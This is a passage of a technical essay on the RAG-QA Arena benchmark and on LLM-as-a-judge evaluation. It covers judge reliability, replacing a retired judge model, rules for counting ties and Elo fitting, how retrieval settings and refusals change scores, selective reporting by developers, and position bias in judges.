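| It is more concise | 12.9% | 15.3% |

The completeness result is the most relevant to RAG-QA Arena, whose judge has to decide which of two true answers contains more information. Even o1 chose the more complete answer in both orders less than half the time. On conciseness, both models scored well below chance, so they must often have preferred the padded answer in both orders. These pairs are deliberately difficult, and the judge in RAG-QA Arena will often face more obvious differences, but the differences between good systems may well be this subtle.

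The judges' correct verdicts were not always based on good reasons. Xu, Bansal and colleagues took six judges that explain their decisions and had GPT-4o check whether each correct verdict rested on the right criterion. When only verdicts that passed this check counted as correct, accuracy fell by about 20 points on average.

Training helps considerably. *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) trained small reward models on only 4,000 pairs of RAG answers. The best of them scored 75.2% on ContextualJudgeBench, against 59.7% for the best general reward model tested. These figures aren't comparable with o1's, because reward models grade each answer separately, so order has no effect and guessing scores 50%. The best model did much better on the tests where o1 was weak, with 81.6% on justified refusals and 76.5% on conciseness.

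The gain depended on the retrieved passages, since versions trained without them scored only 52% to 57%, barely better than guessing. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) found a similar benefit for judges that check short factual answers. Giving them three retrieved passages raised their accuracy in every test, by 3 to 44 points.

These results are evidence against RAG-QA Arena's decision to withhold the passages, but weaker evidence than they might seem. ContextualJudgeBench partly tests faithfulness to the passages, which a judge can hardly assess without them. The judges in the other study were fairly small models with only their own memory to rely on, whereas RAG-QA Arena's judge is a larger model and has the LFRQA answer, which often contains the relevant facts.

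### When the judge model disappears

Researchers can no longer reproduce RAG-QA Arena's original verdicts through OpenAI's standard service, because the judge model, GPT-4-0125-preview, is no longer available there. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, OpenAI shut it down on March 26, 2026, after six months' notice. Preview models may get as little as two weeks' notice. OpenAI also scheduled two of the other candidate judges, GPT-4 Turbo and the original GPT-4o, for shutdown in October 2026.

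The old scores are still a valid record of how eleven systems compared under one judge, but they aren't comparable with a new system's score from a different judge. Suppose a developer replaces the judge from the earlier example with a better one that catches 90% of true wins and wrongly awards a win in only 10% of the other comparisons. A system with a true win rate of 40% would now score 42.0% instead of 44.0%, so it would seem to have got worse when only the judge had improved. To compare old and new systems fairly, someone would have to run the new judge on all of their answers.

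Choosing the new judge also takes some care. OpenAI recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 as a replacement, but it is shutting down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026 and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. It suggests replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-6 Luna, which produced by far the worst ranking in Han and Kim's study. That suggestion is for general use, and a model that suits most purposes can still be a poor judge.

An easy way to check the new judge is to compare it with other models. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), which evaluates RAG on Canadian case law, repeated its evaluation with two other judges and found correlations of 0.68 and 0.73 with the original judge. But different judges may make the same mistakes. Bavaresco (2025) recommends testing a judge against human verdicts on the specific task before using it. RAG-QA Arena's released data make that possible for the 700 questions, although the answers come from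 three models from early 2024. A current judge could agree with people about those answers and still misjudge the stronger systems that developers now want to compare, so it would also need to be tested against some new human verdicts.

A judge with downloadable weights would not have to be replaced, since anyone could keep running the same version. Bavaresco found only a small gap between proprietary models and large open ones in how well they agree with people. In RAG-QA Arena's test for choosing a judge, Mixtral's correlation with people was 0.01 to 0.05 lower than GPT-4-0125-preview's.

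## From verdicts to rankings with wins, ties and Elo ratings

RAG-QA Arena's judge returns about 16,100 verdicts on each system, which the leaderboard combines into one score. When systems have similar results, their order can depend on how much a tie counts.

### How much a tie counts

Suppose a system beats the reference on W questions, ties on T and loses on L, so that the total is n = W + T + L. There are three obvious scores:

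- Win rate = W / n
- Win-plus-tie rate = (W + T) / n
- Half-tie win rate = (W + T/2) / n

The win rate counts a tie as a loss, while the win-plus-tie rate counts it as a win and so ranks systems by how rarely they lose. The half-tie win rate is the average of the other two.

Researchers have not settled on one way to count ties. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI research agents, counts a tie as a win for neither side. *LaoBench* (2025), which tests language models in Lao against a fixed baseline, counts it as half a win for each side.

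Han and colleagues report the win rate and the win-plus-tie rate. The table shows their main 2024 results, for which each system answered from five passages, and adds the half-tie win rate. It omits GPT-4-0125-preview and Command R, which rank sixth and last under all three rules.

| System | Win rate | Win-plus-tie rate | Half-tie win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 41.0% | 38.95% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 34.4% | 39.1% | 36.75% |
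| Mixtral 8x22B | 34.5% | 38.8% | 36.65% |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 33.4% | 37.8% | 35.60% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 32.8% | 37.1% | 34.95% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 27.5% | 31.0% | 29.25% |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.7% | 25.2% | 23.45% |
| Command R+ | 21.1% | 25.8% | 23.45% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.4% | 23.5% | 21.95% |

Two pairs of systems change order depending on whether ties count as wins. Mixtral 8x22B's win rate is 0.1 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo's, a difference of about 16 questions, but GPT-4 Turbo has more ties and a higher win-plus-tie rate. Llama 3 70B also has a higher win rate than Command R+ but a lower win-plus-tie rate, and these two systems are equal when a tie counts as half a win.

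With ten passages instead of five, even first place depends on whether ties count as wins. GPT-4o's win rate rises to 41.3% and GPT-4 Turbo's to 40.6%, but GPT-4 Turbo has the higher win-plus-tie rate, at 45.4% to GPT-4o's 45.0%.

A leaderboard could count a tie as any fraction a of a win. Two systems swap places where a equals the difference between their win rates divided by the difference between their tie rates. For GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo with ten passages, that is 0.7/1.1, or about 0.64. GPT-4o ranks higher when a is below this value and lower when a is above it. The value is 0.25 for Mixtral 8x22B and GPT-4 Turbo with five passages, and exactly 0.5 for Llama 3 70B and Command R+.

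The rule for counting ties has a limited effect on the ranking because this judge rarely declares one. Tie rates in the table range from 3.1% to 4.7%, so changing the rule can't reorder two of these systems if their win rates are more than 1.6 points apart. GPT-4o keeps its lead with five passages under any of the rules.

### Bradley-Terry scores and Elo ratings

Han and colleagues also convert the verdicts into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. When every comparison involves the same reference, these ratings only rescale the win rate with each tie counted as half a win.

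The ratings come from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor i a strength x_i. The probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x_i − x_j))).

Only the difference between two strengths matters. If they are equal, the probability is 50%. Elo ratings express the same strengths in different units, so the probability becomes 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)). A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one.

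The model does not allow for ties. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) describe how Chatbot Arena therefore counted each tie as half a win for each side. A fitting procedure then finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable.

With a fixed reference, we can do this fit by hand. Let h be a system's half-tie win rate and p the model's probability that the system beats the reference. The system's n verdicts contribute

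n × [h ln p + (1 − h) ln(1 − p)]

to the logarithm of the probability of the data, which the fit maximises. The system never meets any other opponent, so its strength appears only in this term. The derivative with respect to the strength gap between system and reference is n(h − p), which is zero when p = h. The best fit is therefore the one that reproduces the half-tie win rate exactly. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the gap gives

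x_system − x_reference = ln(h / (1 − h)).

This is the log-odds of the half-tie win rate, h. In Elo points, the gap is 400 × log10(h / (1 − h)). *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) uses the same log-odds formula to estimate the difference in quality between two answers from a judge's preference.

The published ratings confirm this. LFRQA is rated 1144 and GPT-4o 1066. That 78-point gap implies a score of 1 / (1 + 10^(78/400)) = 39.0% for GPT-4o against LFRQA, and its actual half-tie win rate is 38.95%. For all nine systems in the table, the rate implied by the Elo rating is within 0.1 percentage points of the actual one.

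The log-odds always rise with h, so this Elo ranking must match the win-rate ranking if ties count as half a win. Their agreement is therefore not independent evidence that either is right.

Elo ratings also predict the results of comparisons that were never made. GPT-4o is rated 250 points above Command R, which implies that the judge would prefer GPT-4o's answer about 81% of the time if it compared the two directly. This prediction might be wrong, because it assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive and that a single number per system is enough to describe them.

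### Comparing the systems directly

Han and colleagues tested this by having the same judge compare all 55 pairs of systems on 700 questions, and then on 1,400. They added these verdicts to the comparisons with LFRQA and refitted the ratings.

| Competitor | LFRQA comparisons only | With all pairs on 700 questions | With all pairs on 1,400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFRQA | 1144 | 1145 | 1146 |
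| GPT-4o | 1066 | 1081 | 1085 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1050 | 1058 | 1065 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 1049 | 1059 | 1063 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 1041 | 1047 | 1052 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 1036 | 1034 | 1037 |
| GPT-4-0125-preview | 1008 | 1005 | 1008 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 991 | 991 | 987 |
| Llama 3 70B | 939 | 931 | 930 |
| Command R+ | 938 | 931 | 924 |
| Llama 3 8B | 924 | 910 | 903 |
| Command R | 816 | 802 | 796 |

They report that the final order differs from the win-plus-tie order by only one swap, between Llama 3 70B and Command R+, which matches the tables. It also differs from the win-rate order by one swap, between GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral 8x22B. The half-tie win rate comes closer to the final order than either published rate, since it reverses no pair and only gives Llama 3 70B and Command R+ the same score.

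Han and colleagues also say that the 95% confidence intervals in the final column separate the systems. This is true of most of them, but GPT-4 Turbo's interval (1063 to 1068) overlaps with Mixtral 8x22B's (1060 to 1066). With 700 questions, Mixtral was one point ahead, so the data don't show which of the two is better. The intervals for Llama 3 70B and Command R+ meet at 927.

They conclude that comparing systems with LFRQA alone is "both efficient and reliable". The test supports this to some extent. The judge made 77,000 direct comparisons, and no system moved more than one place. If the judge's preferences had often been circular, we would expect larger changes in the ranking.

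But the new ratings still include all the old data, which weakens the test. Each system has about 16,100 verdicts against LFRQA and 14,000 against other systems, so more than half of the data behind the final column comes from the comparisons it is supposed to check. A better test would fit ratings to the comparisons between systems alone and compare them with the ranking from LFRQA. Anyone could do this, since Han and colleagues have released the verdicts on the 1,400 questions. Even this test wouldn't detect a judge that favours a particular system in every comparison, because the same judge made all of them.

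The direct comparisons also changed the size of the gaps. GPT-4o's lead over Command R grew from 250 points to 289, which raises its predicted head-to-head win rate from 81% to 84%. Sampling error would not explain a change this large. Comparison with LFRQA may understate the differences between strong and weak systems. The mix of questions could also explain the change, since the direct comparisons took equal numbers from each domain, whereas finance alone makes up 22% of the full test set.

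At the original price per verdict, the 77,000 direct comparisons would have cost about $1,400, less than half the $3,300 for the comparisons with LFRQA. So for a small leaderboard, the fixed reference saves money only if the number of questions stays the same.

### How precise the rates are

A win rate would differ slightly on another set of similar questions. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(w(1 − w)/n), where w is the win rate and n is the number of questions. For GPT-4o's 36.9% on 16,100 questions, this gives ±0.7 percentage points. The same calculation for its half-tie win rate, converted to the Elo scale, gives about ±5 Elo points, which matches the interval that Han and colleagues obtained by repeatedly resampling the verdicts.

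To make the public leaderboard cheaper, they planned to use only 10–20% of the questions, which would cut the cost per system from $300 to between $30 and $60. The margins would be considerably wider:

| Questions | Margin of error | Interval for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 16,100 (all) | ±0.7 points | 36.2% to 37.6% |
| 3,220 (20%) | ±1.7 points | 35.2% to 38.6% |
| 1,610 (10%) | ±2.4 points | 34.5% to 39.3% |

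The margin of error for a difference between two systems is wider still. GPT-4o leads Mixtral 8x22B by 2.4 points. If the errors in their win rates were independent, the margin of error for that lead would be ±1.0 points on the full set, ±2.3 on the 20% sample and ±3.3 on the 10% sample. The 10% sample might therefore fail to show that GPT-4o is ahead. The real margins are probably somewhat narrower, because both systems answer the same questions and will often do badly on the same ones.

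Results for single domains would lose the most precision. Science has 1,423 questions, so a 10% sample would contain about 142, and GPT-4o's win rate of 42.8% there would have a margin of error of about ±8 points. Even with all the science questions, the margin is ±2.6 points, larger than Mixtral 8x22B's 2.2-point lead over GPT-4o in that domain.

These margins only describe the luck of which questions are in the test, not the judge's consistent errors.

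### What a tie can mean

Counting a tie as half a win makes sense if a tie shows that two competitors are about equally good. For this reason, a draw in an arena moves the two competitors' ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned this assumption in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, suggesting that a draw often depends more on the question than on how close the competitors are in ability. If the question is easy enough, a strong model and a weak one will both answer it well.

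They used three sets of human votes from Chatbot Arena and related sites, in which 30–40% of the contests were draws. Going through the votes in order, they predicted each result from the current ratings and then updated the ratings. Ignoring draws in the updates made the predictions slightly more accurate, even though the draws still had to be predicted. The relative gain averaged 1.1% for Bradley-Terry ratings and 3.0% for Elo. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain was not an effect of using less data.

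They then had GPT-4.1 score the questions in 3,000 contests for difficulty and subjectivity, each on a scale of 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on questions that scored 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those that scored 0 for subjectivity. Models with similar ratings were hardly more likely to draw than models with very different ones.

This is decent evidence that draws don't reliably indicate equal ability, but the gains in accuracy are small, and most levels of difficulty made no significant difference. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, reports that ties are concentrated among pairs of models with small preference margins, which points the other way. Lee measures closeness by the votes between two particular models, whereas Tang and colleagues use overall ratings, which could hide that two models are unusually similar on the questions where they met.

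RAG-QA Arena's results suggest that the frequency of ties depends heavily on the type of question. The judge declared ties on 4.9% to 9.0% of biomedical questions, depending on the system, compared with 1.9% to 3.4% of questions about writing. All eleven systems had more ties in biomedicine. Two correct answers to a factual biomedical question have little room to differ, whereas advice about writing can be more or less complete. The shorter biomedical references may also contribute.

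If easy questions caused all the ties, the ties would not affect the order much, because all the systems answer the same questions. Close systems swap places because of the remaining differences in their tie rates, which are harder to interpret. Command R+ might match the reference more often than Llama 3 70B does, or more of its answers might be hard to judge. The judge's instructions prescribe a tie both when two answers look equally good and when it is too hard to judge, so the tie rates don't distinguish between these cases.

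In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) separate three kinds of ties in RAG evaluation. Some are between equivalent answers, some are on borderline pairs where people don't see a clear winner either, and some occur because the judge misses a real difference. One test uses 100 pairs of answers that reach the same correct conclusion, but one answer in each pair omits or weakens a necessary step in the evidence. Two annotators both preferred the fuller answer in 91 pairs. As the researchers gave judge models stricter instructions to ignore the look of citations, the judges began to call some of these pairs ties. When one answer was wrong, they still picked the correct one at least 93% of the time. A stricter prompt can thus remove a bias but also make the judge miss real differences in evidence.

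RAG-QA Arena's original judge probably didn't lose much in this way, because it declared few ties, fewer than people did. A replacement could behave differently. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 compared 3,662 pairs of answers that it had scored identically when grading them separately. It could declare a tie but picked a winner in 97.9% of the pairs, and it was right 78.5% of the time. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), by contrast, judges comparing the relevance of search results declared ties in roughly 24% to 45% of cases.

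With tie rates that high, the scoring rule would matter far more than it did in 2024. If two systems had the same win rate but tie rates of 30% and 40%, they would be 5 points apart on the half-tie win rate and 10 points apart on the win-plus-tie rate.

### Statistical models of ties

A more elaborate statistical model still requires choosing how much a tie counts. Ameli and colleagues describe two classic extensions of Bradley-Terry. In the Rao-Kupper model, a tie occurs when the difference between two competitors falls below the threshold at which the judge can notice it. In the Davidson model, the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two competitors' strengths (here meaning e^x), with a constant that sets how common ties are.

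When every comparison involves the reference and all systems share one constant for ties, each model ranks systems by a simple counting rule. Suppose a system has W wins, T ties and L losses. Fitting the Davidson model sets the expected number of wins plus half the expected ties equal to W + T/2. This expected total rises with the system's strength, so the model ranks systems by win rate, with each tie counted as half a win. In the Rao-Kupper model, the fitted strength depends on the ratio of W + T to L + T, which counts each tie as a full win for both sides.

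*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists both of these counting rules as standard ways to handle ties, along with dropping ties altogether. Llama 3 70B and Command R+ show that all three can disagree:

| Treatment of ties | Llama 3 70B | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 22.5% | 22.1% |
| Half a win for each side (Davidson order) | 23.45% | 23.45% |
| A full win for each side (Rao-Kupper order) | 24.3% | 24.6% |

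Simple models that apply one tie constant to every pair also fit some data badly. On Chatbot Arena's votes, Ameli and colleagues found that their predicted ties had errors of more than 10%, and that letting the tendency to tie vary between competitors gave a much better fit. If each system in RAG-QA Arena had its own constant, the Davidson model would rank the systems by their ratio of wins to losses, as if ties were dropped, and Llama 3 70B would be ahead.

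None of these models can determine from the counts alone what the judge's ties mean. Publishing both the win rate and the tie rate, as Han and colleagues in effect do, is more useful for close systems because readers can then work out the order under any of the rules.

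## Retrieval settings, refusals and reporting choices that change a score

RAG-QA Arena's 2024 ranking lists language models by name, but each score depends on the retriever, the number of passages and the prompt as well as the model. Changing any of these can shift a system's score by more than the gaps between the leading models.

### Five passages or ten

Han and colleagues reran the top three models with ten retrieved passages instead of five. The table shows the models' win rates against LFRQA.

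| Model | 5 passages | 10 passages | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 41.3% | 4.4 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 34.4% | 40.6% | 6.2 points |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 34.5% | 38.1% | 3.6 points |

Mixtral with ten passages did better than GPT-4o with five. GPT-4 Turbo gained more from going from five passages to ten than the 4.1 points between first and fifth place in the main ranking. It gained most in finance, where its win rate rose from 40.6% to 49.3%. That makes sense, because the top five passages contain a marked answer for only about half of the finance questions.

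Han and colleagues conclude that the two GPT-4 models are better at finding useful information in a long, noisy context. This is plausible for GPT-4 Turbo, but GPT-4o gained only 0.8 points more than Mixtral, which could be chance. Refusals might also explain part of the difference. With five passages, GPT-4 Turbo declined to answer 14.1% of the questions and Mixtral 9.9%, so GPT-4 Turbo had more room to improve if the extra passages allowed it to answer questions it had declined.

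### GPT-4o's prompt

The prompt tells each model to rely only on the passages and to reply "I couldn't find an answer" if they contain nothing helpful. It then asks the model to think step by step in fewer than 50 words before answering.

With this prompt, GPT-4o refused to answer 48.3% of the questions. Han and colleagues read 20 of these refusals and found that in 16 of them GPT-4o had written an answer in its reasoning before refusing. They removed the step-by-step instruction only for GPT-4o, and its refusal rate fell to 16.9%. GPT-4o's published score comes from this second run.

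The first run has no reported score, but we can estimate one. If every refusal loses to the reference, GPT-4o's 36.9% win rate comes from the 83.1% of questions it answered, so it won 44.4% of those. If it won the same share of the 51.7% it answered with the original prompt, its overall win rate would be about 23%, which would put it seventh instead of first. The true figure may be a little higher, since the questions it refused were probably harder than average.

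There is a good case for changing GPT-4o's prompt, because a model that finds an answer but doesn't give it is failing at the format, and ranking GPT-4o seventh for this would mislead most readers. But the other ten models kept the original prompt, and some of them might also have improved with a different one. Llama 3 70B is the obvious candidate, because it refused twice as often as the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

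| Model | Refusals | Win rate on all questions | Win rate when it answers, if refusals always lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (changed prompt) | 16.9% | 36.9% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 14.1% | 34.4% | 40.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 9.9% | 34.5% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 25.7% | 21.7% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.6% | 20.4% | 23.3% |

The two Llama models are only 1.3 points apart in the ranking, but almost 6 points apart on the questions they answered. The last column isn't a fair ranking either, since a model that refuses hard questions is scored on easier ones. Still, it suggests that Llama 3 70B ranks low largely because it refused so often. Han and colleagues say that the prompt failed only for GPT-4o, but they don't describe a similar check of the other models' refusals.

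They also say they aimed for a reliable evaluation method, not the best prompt for each model. That is reasonable, but the table therefore compares models under one prompt that suits some better than others, with an exception for the model that came first.

### How the comparison treats a refusal

A refusal will nearly always lose. The LFRQA answer contains information, and under the judge's rules the answer with more true information wins when neither contains anything false. The rules don't mention refusals. Taken literally, they mean a refusal would beat a reference answer with a mistake, because a refusal contains no false information, but only if the judge noticed the mistake.

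This is harsh when the retriever has failed. The annotators had documents that answer the question, so LFRQA has an answer even if the system's five passages are useless. A system that then refuses has followed its prompt, but it gets the same score as one that made up an answer.

Guessing therefore scores better than refusing. Suppose the retriever finds nothing useful for 30% of the questions. System A refuses to answer any of them, while system B answers from memory despite its instructions and beats the reference on a fifth of them. B gains 6 points over A, but A would be the better choice for a company that wants answers drawn only from its own documents.

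It's hard to tell how many of the refusals in 2024 were justified. All eleven models refused about 1.5 to 3 times as often in finance as in technology, although the retriever's success rate was about the same in both. Either the passages without a marked answer were more useful in technology, or the models relied more on what they already knew about computers. A leaderboard could use RobustQA's marked spans to separate refusals where the passages contained an answer from refusals where they didn't. Publishing both rates beside the win rate would show which systems refuse sensibly.

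### Two developers' own results

Later users of the benchmark changed most of these settings at once. Contextual AI scored 71.2% in Singh's *Benchmarking Contextual RAG Agents*, an early 2025 post about the company's own product. The best rival combination scored 66.8%. Singh calls the lead "a 5.4% improvement", but it is 4.4 points, or 6.6% in relative terms.

According to a footnote, every system retrieved 100 passages, a second model re-ranked them, and the language model received the top eight. All systems used the same prompt and gave answers of about 60 words, partly because judge models tend to favour long answers. The score is the half-tie win rate. Singh says the results are comparable with the 2024 table apart from this "minor difference" in counting ties.

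The scoring rule matters far less than the other changes. GPT-4o's half-tie win rate in 2024 was 38.95%, only about 2 points above its win rate. Singh attributes most of the improvement over the 2024 scores to modern retrieval with re-ranking, which is consistent with the large gains from doubling the number of passages. The language models were also newer. So the rise from 39% to 71% can't be credited to any one component, and it is weak evidence of how Contextual AI's language model compares with the models of 2024.

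The comparison between 71.2% and 66.8% is much fairer because the systems used the same prompt and the same numbers of passages. If the company used close to the full question set, the 4.4-point gap is also too large to be chance. But the company was reporting on its own product, and it chose and configured the competitors. The product is also meant to say "I don't know" when it lacks evidence, a useful feature that this benchmark would penalise.

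In March 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported results for its literature-search system PaperQA2 on the science questions only. Rodriques and Skarlinski report that it scored more than 10 points above any other tool, with a 12.4% lead over the closest one. They sensibly chose science because PaperQA2 is for scientists, but the results don't show how it would do on finance or cooking.

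They also complain that Contextual AI did not make clear how many passages it retrieved. Singh's footnote gives that number, but not the wording of the prompt. The complaint suggests that FutureHouse took its competitors' scores from Contextual AI's results. If so, PaperQA2's lead is based on comparing systems that different organisations ran under different settings. Rodriques and Skarlinski also call PaperQA2's re-ranking and summarising step expensive, so some of the lead may come from spending more on each question.

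FutureHouse made its test easier to repeat. Edison Scientific's *Measuring PaperQA2 with LFRQA* is a tutorial that covers the process from downloading the 1.7 million documents to running the benchmark. It also includes a quick trial on the first 1% of the documents, using only the questions that refer to them. The trial is useful for checking that the code works, but its score would be far too high to compare with a full run because the retriever searches 99% fewer wrong documents.

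### A much smaller collection

Collection size probably also explains some unusually high scores in academic papers. *NodeRAG* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that turns documents into a graph of entities, events and summaries before searching them. With GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, the system's win-plus-tie rate ranged from 79.4% in writing to 97.7% in finance. Even plain retrieval with the same model reached 92.6% in finance. The best finance rate in the 2024 paper was 53.7%, from GPT-4 Turbo with ten passages.

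GPT-4o-mini is very unlikely to have been so much better than GPT-4 Turbo. The plain system read about 9,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, several times as much as ten passages of at most 100 words. It also searched much less text, since the science collection had 1.43 million tokens in all, while the original has over three million passages.

There were probably fewer questions too. Nearly all the published rates are multiples of 1/175, which suggests 175 questions per domain. With that many questions, the margin of error for a rate of 80% would be about ±6 points.

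These results are best read as a comparison among the five systems in the study. Xu, Zheng and colleagues took more care than most to make that comparison fair. Unlike the change to GPT-4o's prompt in 2024, their answer prompt applied to every system. They also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0. In a separate test on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning, the rival system GraphRAG improved from 37.1% to 41.7% when they replaced its default prompt and search settings with their own.

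The choice of score matters. On lifestyle questions, GraphRAG had a win-plus-tie rate of 86.3% against the LFRQA reference answers, compared with 82.9% for HyDE, which searches for passages that resemble a hypothetical answer. That gap is only about six questions, so it may be chance. But when the judge compared the two systems directly, HyDE won 54.9% of the questions and GraphRAG 35.4%. When nearly every answer at least ties with the reference, few questions distinguish the systems.

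### What the settings allow us to compare

The table summarises how the four sets of results differ.

| Source | Questions | What the model read | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | About 16,100 in seven domains | 5 or 10 passages | Win rate and win-plus-tie rate |
| Singh | Number not stated | Best 8 of 100 passages | Half-tie win rate |
| Rodriques and Skarlinski | 1,404 in science | Summaries of re-ranked passages | Treatment of ties not stated |
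| Xu, Zheng and colleagues | Probably 175 in each of six domains | About 3,300 to 9,600 tokens | Win-plus-tie rate |

Scores are broadly comparable only within a row, with reservations about GPT-4o's prompt in the first row and the competitors' scores in the third.

The choice of domains can also affect the order. Xu, Zheng and colleagues left out biomedicine, where GPT-4o did unusually well in 2024. Removing biomedicine from the original results lowers GPT-4o's win rate to 34.7%, while Mixtral 8x22B and GPT-4 Turbo both stay at about 34.2%. GPT-4o's lead over Mixtral shrinks from 2.4 points to about 0.5, which is within the margin of error.

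### Choosing which results to publish

A developer who tries several configurations and publishes only the best tends to report too high a score. Suppose ten versions of a system each have a true win rate of 37%. On a 10% sample of the questions, the standard error is 1.2 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten would score almost 2 points too high on average. On the full set, the excess would be 0.6 points. Because the versions answer the same questions, their errors are correlated and the actual excess would be smaller.

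The best evidence that developers select results in this way comes from Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and that the site let some companies publish only the version they preferred. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

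LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes how much this matters. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who picks the highest of several scores benefits from that noise. LMArena's objection to the estimated size of the effect is stronger. The study's simulation gave gains of 50 to 100 points, but these depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. Neither side is neutral, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on it.

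New votes would not correct a lucky score on RAG-QA Arena, because its questions never change. Its questions and reference answers are also public, so a developer can tune a system to them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that training a model on a mixture with 70% Chatbot Arena data raised its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena-Hard, like RAG-QA Arena, uses a fixed set of questions and a judge model. LMArena replies that this makes Arena-Hard unrepresentative of Chatbot Arena, but the shared design makes the result more relevant to RAG-QA Arena.

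Outsiders cannot tell whether Contextual AI or FutureHouse hid worse results, and none of this is evidence that they did. Chatbot Arena, by contrast, has an operator who can set rules. The study recommended that the site publish every score permanently. By April 2026 the site, now called Arena, had begun to require written confirmation that a model tested before release is identical to the released one.

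RAG-QA Arena doesn't seem to have a maintained public leaderboard, although Han and colleagues planned one. Amazon's repository has the code and the results for the original eleven models, but it had gone almost two years without an update, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. *ASTRA-QA* (2026), a newer test of question answering over documents, still cites the benchmark. New scores appear in papers and company posts, where each developer chooses the settings and what to publish.

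## Position bias, length bias and random variation in verdicts

Even when every system runs under the same settings, a verdict can depend on which answer the judge read first, which answer is longer, and chance. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, showed how large these effects can be by comparing LightRAG with itself. LightRAG builds a graph of the entities in a set of documents and their relations, then searches it to answer questions. The researchers ran it twice on the same questions and had GPT-4o-mini pick the better answer to each. It preferred run A on 90% of the questions and run B on 10%. Four other judge models also declared A the winner.

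A's answers were longer and always came first, and the judge went through the questions only once. Two runs of one system should produce answers of about the same average length, so A probably had the longer answers by design, which makes 90% a worst case. But this was the usual method in research on graph-based retrieval, where the new system's answer often came first and the judge couldn't declare a tie. RAG-QA Arena shuffles the order and allows ties, so it avoids the worst of these problems.

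### Position bias

The standard way to measure position bias is to swap the two answers and ask the judge again. If quality determines the verdict, the same answer wins both times. When Zeng and colleagues swapped the answers from two LightRAG runs, the win rates differed by more than 30 points, and the judge favored the answer that came first. They suggest that language models attend most to the start of a text.

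That can't be the whole explanation, because the same judge favours the opposite position in other tests. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined comparisons of summaries in which the order affected the verdict. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary in 273 of 329 such cases and the first in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second in 794 of 908 and the first in one.

Position bias seems to depend heavily on the layout of the prompt. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare pairs of summaries of 200 news articles, with the article placed either before or after the two summaries. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever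 came second for 1%. With the article last, the figures were 7% and 26%. RAG-QA Arena's judge sees no documents, so the only way to know its position bias is to measure it with its own prompt.

Estimates of the bias vary just as much. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost none in five judges, whose preference for the first answer over the second never exceeded 4 percentage points. But that test was easy, because the two answers were identical and the judges could declare a tie. When Zarei and colleagues' judges had to choose between two different summaries of similar length, swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of the verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for the much weaker Llama 3 8B.

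*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) tested two judges on summaries from ordinary RAG and two versions of GraphRAG. (This Han is unconnected with RAG-QA Arena.) The "local" version searches for details about particular entities, and the "global" version searches broad summaries of the whole collection. The judges compared GraphRAG summaries with RAG summaries and decided which was more comprehensive and which was more diverse. The table gives GraphRAG's win rates on meeting transcripts.

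| GraphRAG version and criterion | Judge | GraphRAG first | GraphRAG second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, comprehensiveness | GPT-4o | 97% | 12% | 54% |
| Local, comprehensiveness | GPT-5.4 | 44% | 12% | 28% |
| Local, diversity | GPT-4o | 91% | 82% | 87% |
| Local, diversity | GPT-5.4 | 62% | 38% | 50% |
| Global, comprehensiveness | GPT-4o | 59% | 0% | 29% |
| Global, comprehensiveness | GPT-5.4 | 6% | 0% | 3% |
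| Global, diversity | GPT-4o | 91% | 91% | 91% |
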